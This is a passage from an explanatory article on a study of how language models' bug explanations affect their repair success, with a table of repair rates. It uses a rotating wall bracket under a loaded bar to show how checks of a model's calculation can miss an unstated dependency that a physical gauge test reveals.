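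For DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the code or the failing test raised the score by about 0.8 to 1.2 points out of six, while adding the docstring lowered it by about 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-5-mini benefited mainly from excerpts of only the lines most closely connected with the failure. For a pump that keeps tripping, the protection settings and trip log might correspond to the code and tests, and a general description of the pump to the docstring. This comparison is speculative because the study did not test physical equipment.

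Porbeck and colleagues then had each model try to repair the bugs, with and without its explanation. The table compares repairs made without an explanation to those based on the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of explanations. Most of the runs combined three kinds of evidence.

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
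| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |

For two of the models, repairs based on poor explanations succeeded less often than repairs attempted without an explanation. A poor explanation may therefore be worse than none, but the evidence is limited. Easy bugs probably led to both better explanations and better repairs, and each model made only 36 attempts without an explanation. Each model also helped to score its own explanations. A repair counted as successful if it passed the test that had failed, so a successful repair could still have broken something else.

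### When nobody wrote the dependency down

Suppose the bar's wall bracket rotates slightly under load, but neither the brief nor the model mentions it. Every check above could still pass.

| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rerun with a line removed | The prompt has no line about the bracket to remove |
| Tighter deflection limit | The model correctly chooses a stiffer bar but still assumes a rigid wall |
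| Finite-element analysis | The software analyses a rigid support and passes the 20 × 50 mm bar at 1.90 mm |
| Logic check of the claims | The claims support the conclusion for a rigid wall |
| Solver's reasons | The bracket is not a constraint, so it cannot appear among the reasons |

Asking a model to list its assumptions may lead it to mention the bracket, and giving it the option of a "flawed" status may encourage it to question the brief. Both depend on the model considering how the wall holds the bar. A colleague who has installed similar brackets might be more likely to ask about this.

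A physical test can reveal the bracket's effect even if nobody thought of the bracket in advance. The calculation predicts that the bar will sink 1.90 mm with the full 2 kN on the free end. If the bracket rotates by 0.07°, a gauge will show about 2.5 mm. The engineer can tell from the extra 0.6 mm that the calculation has left something out, but not what it is.
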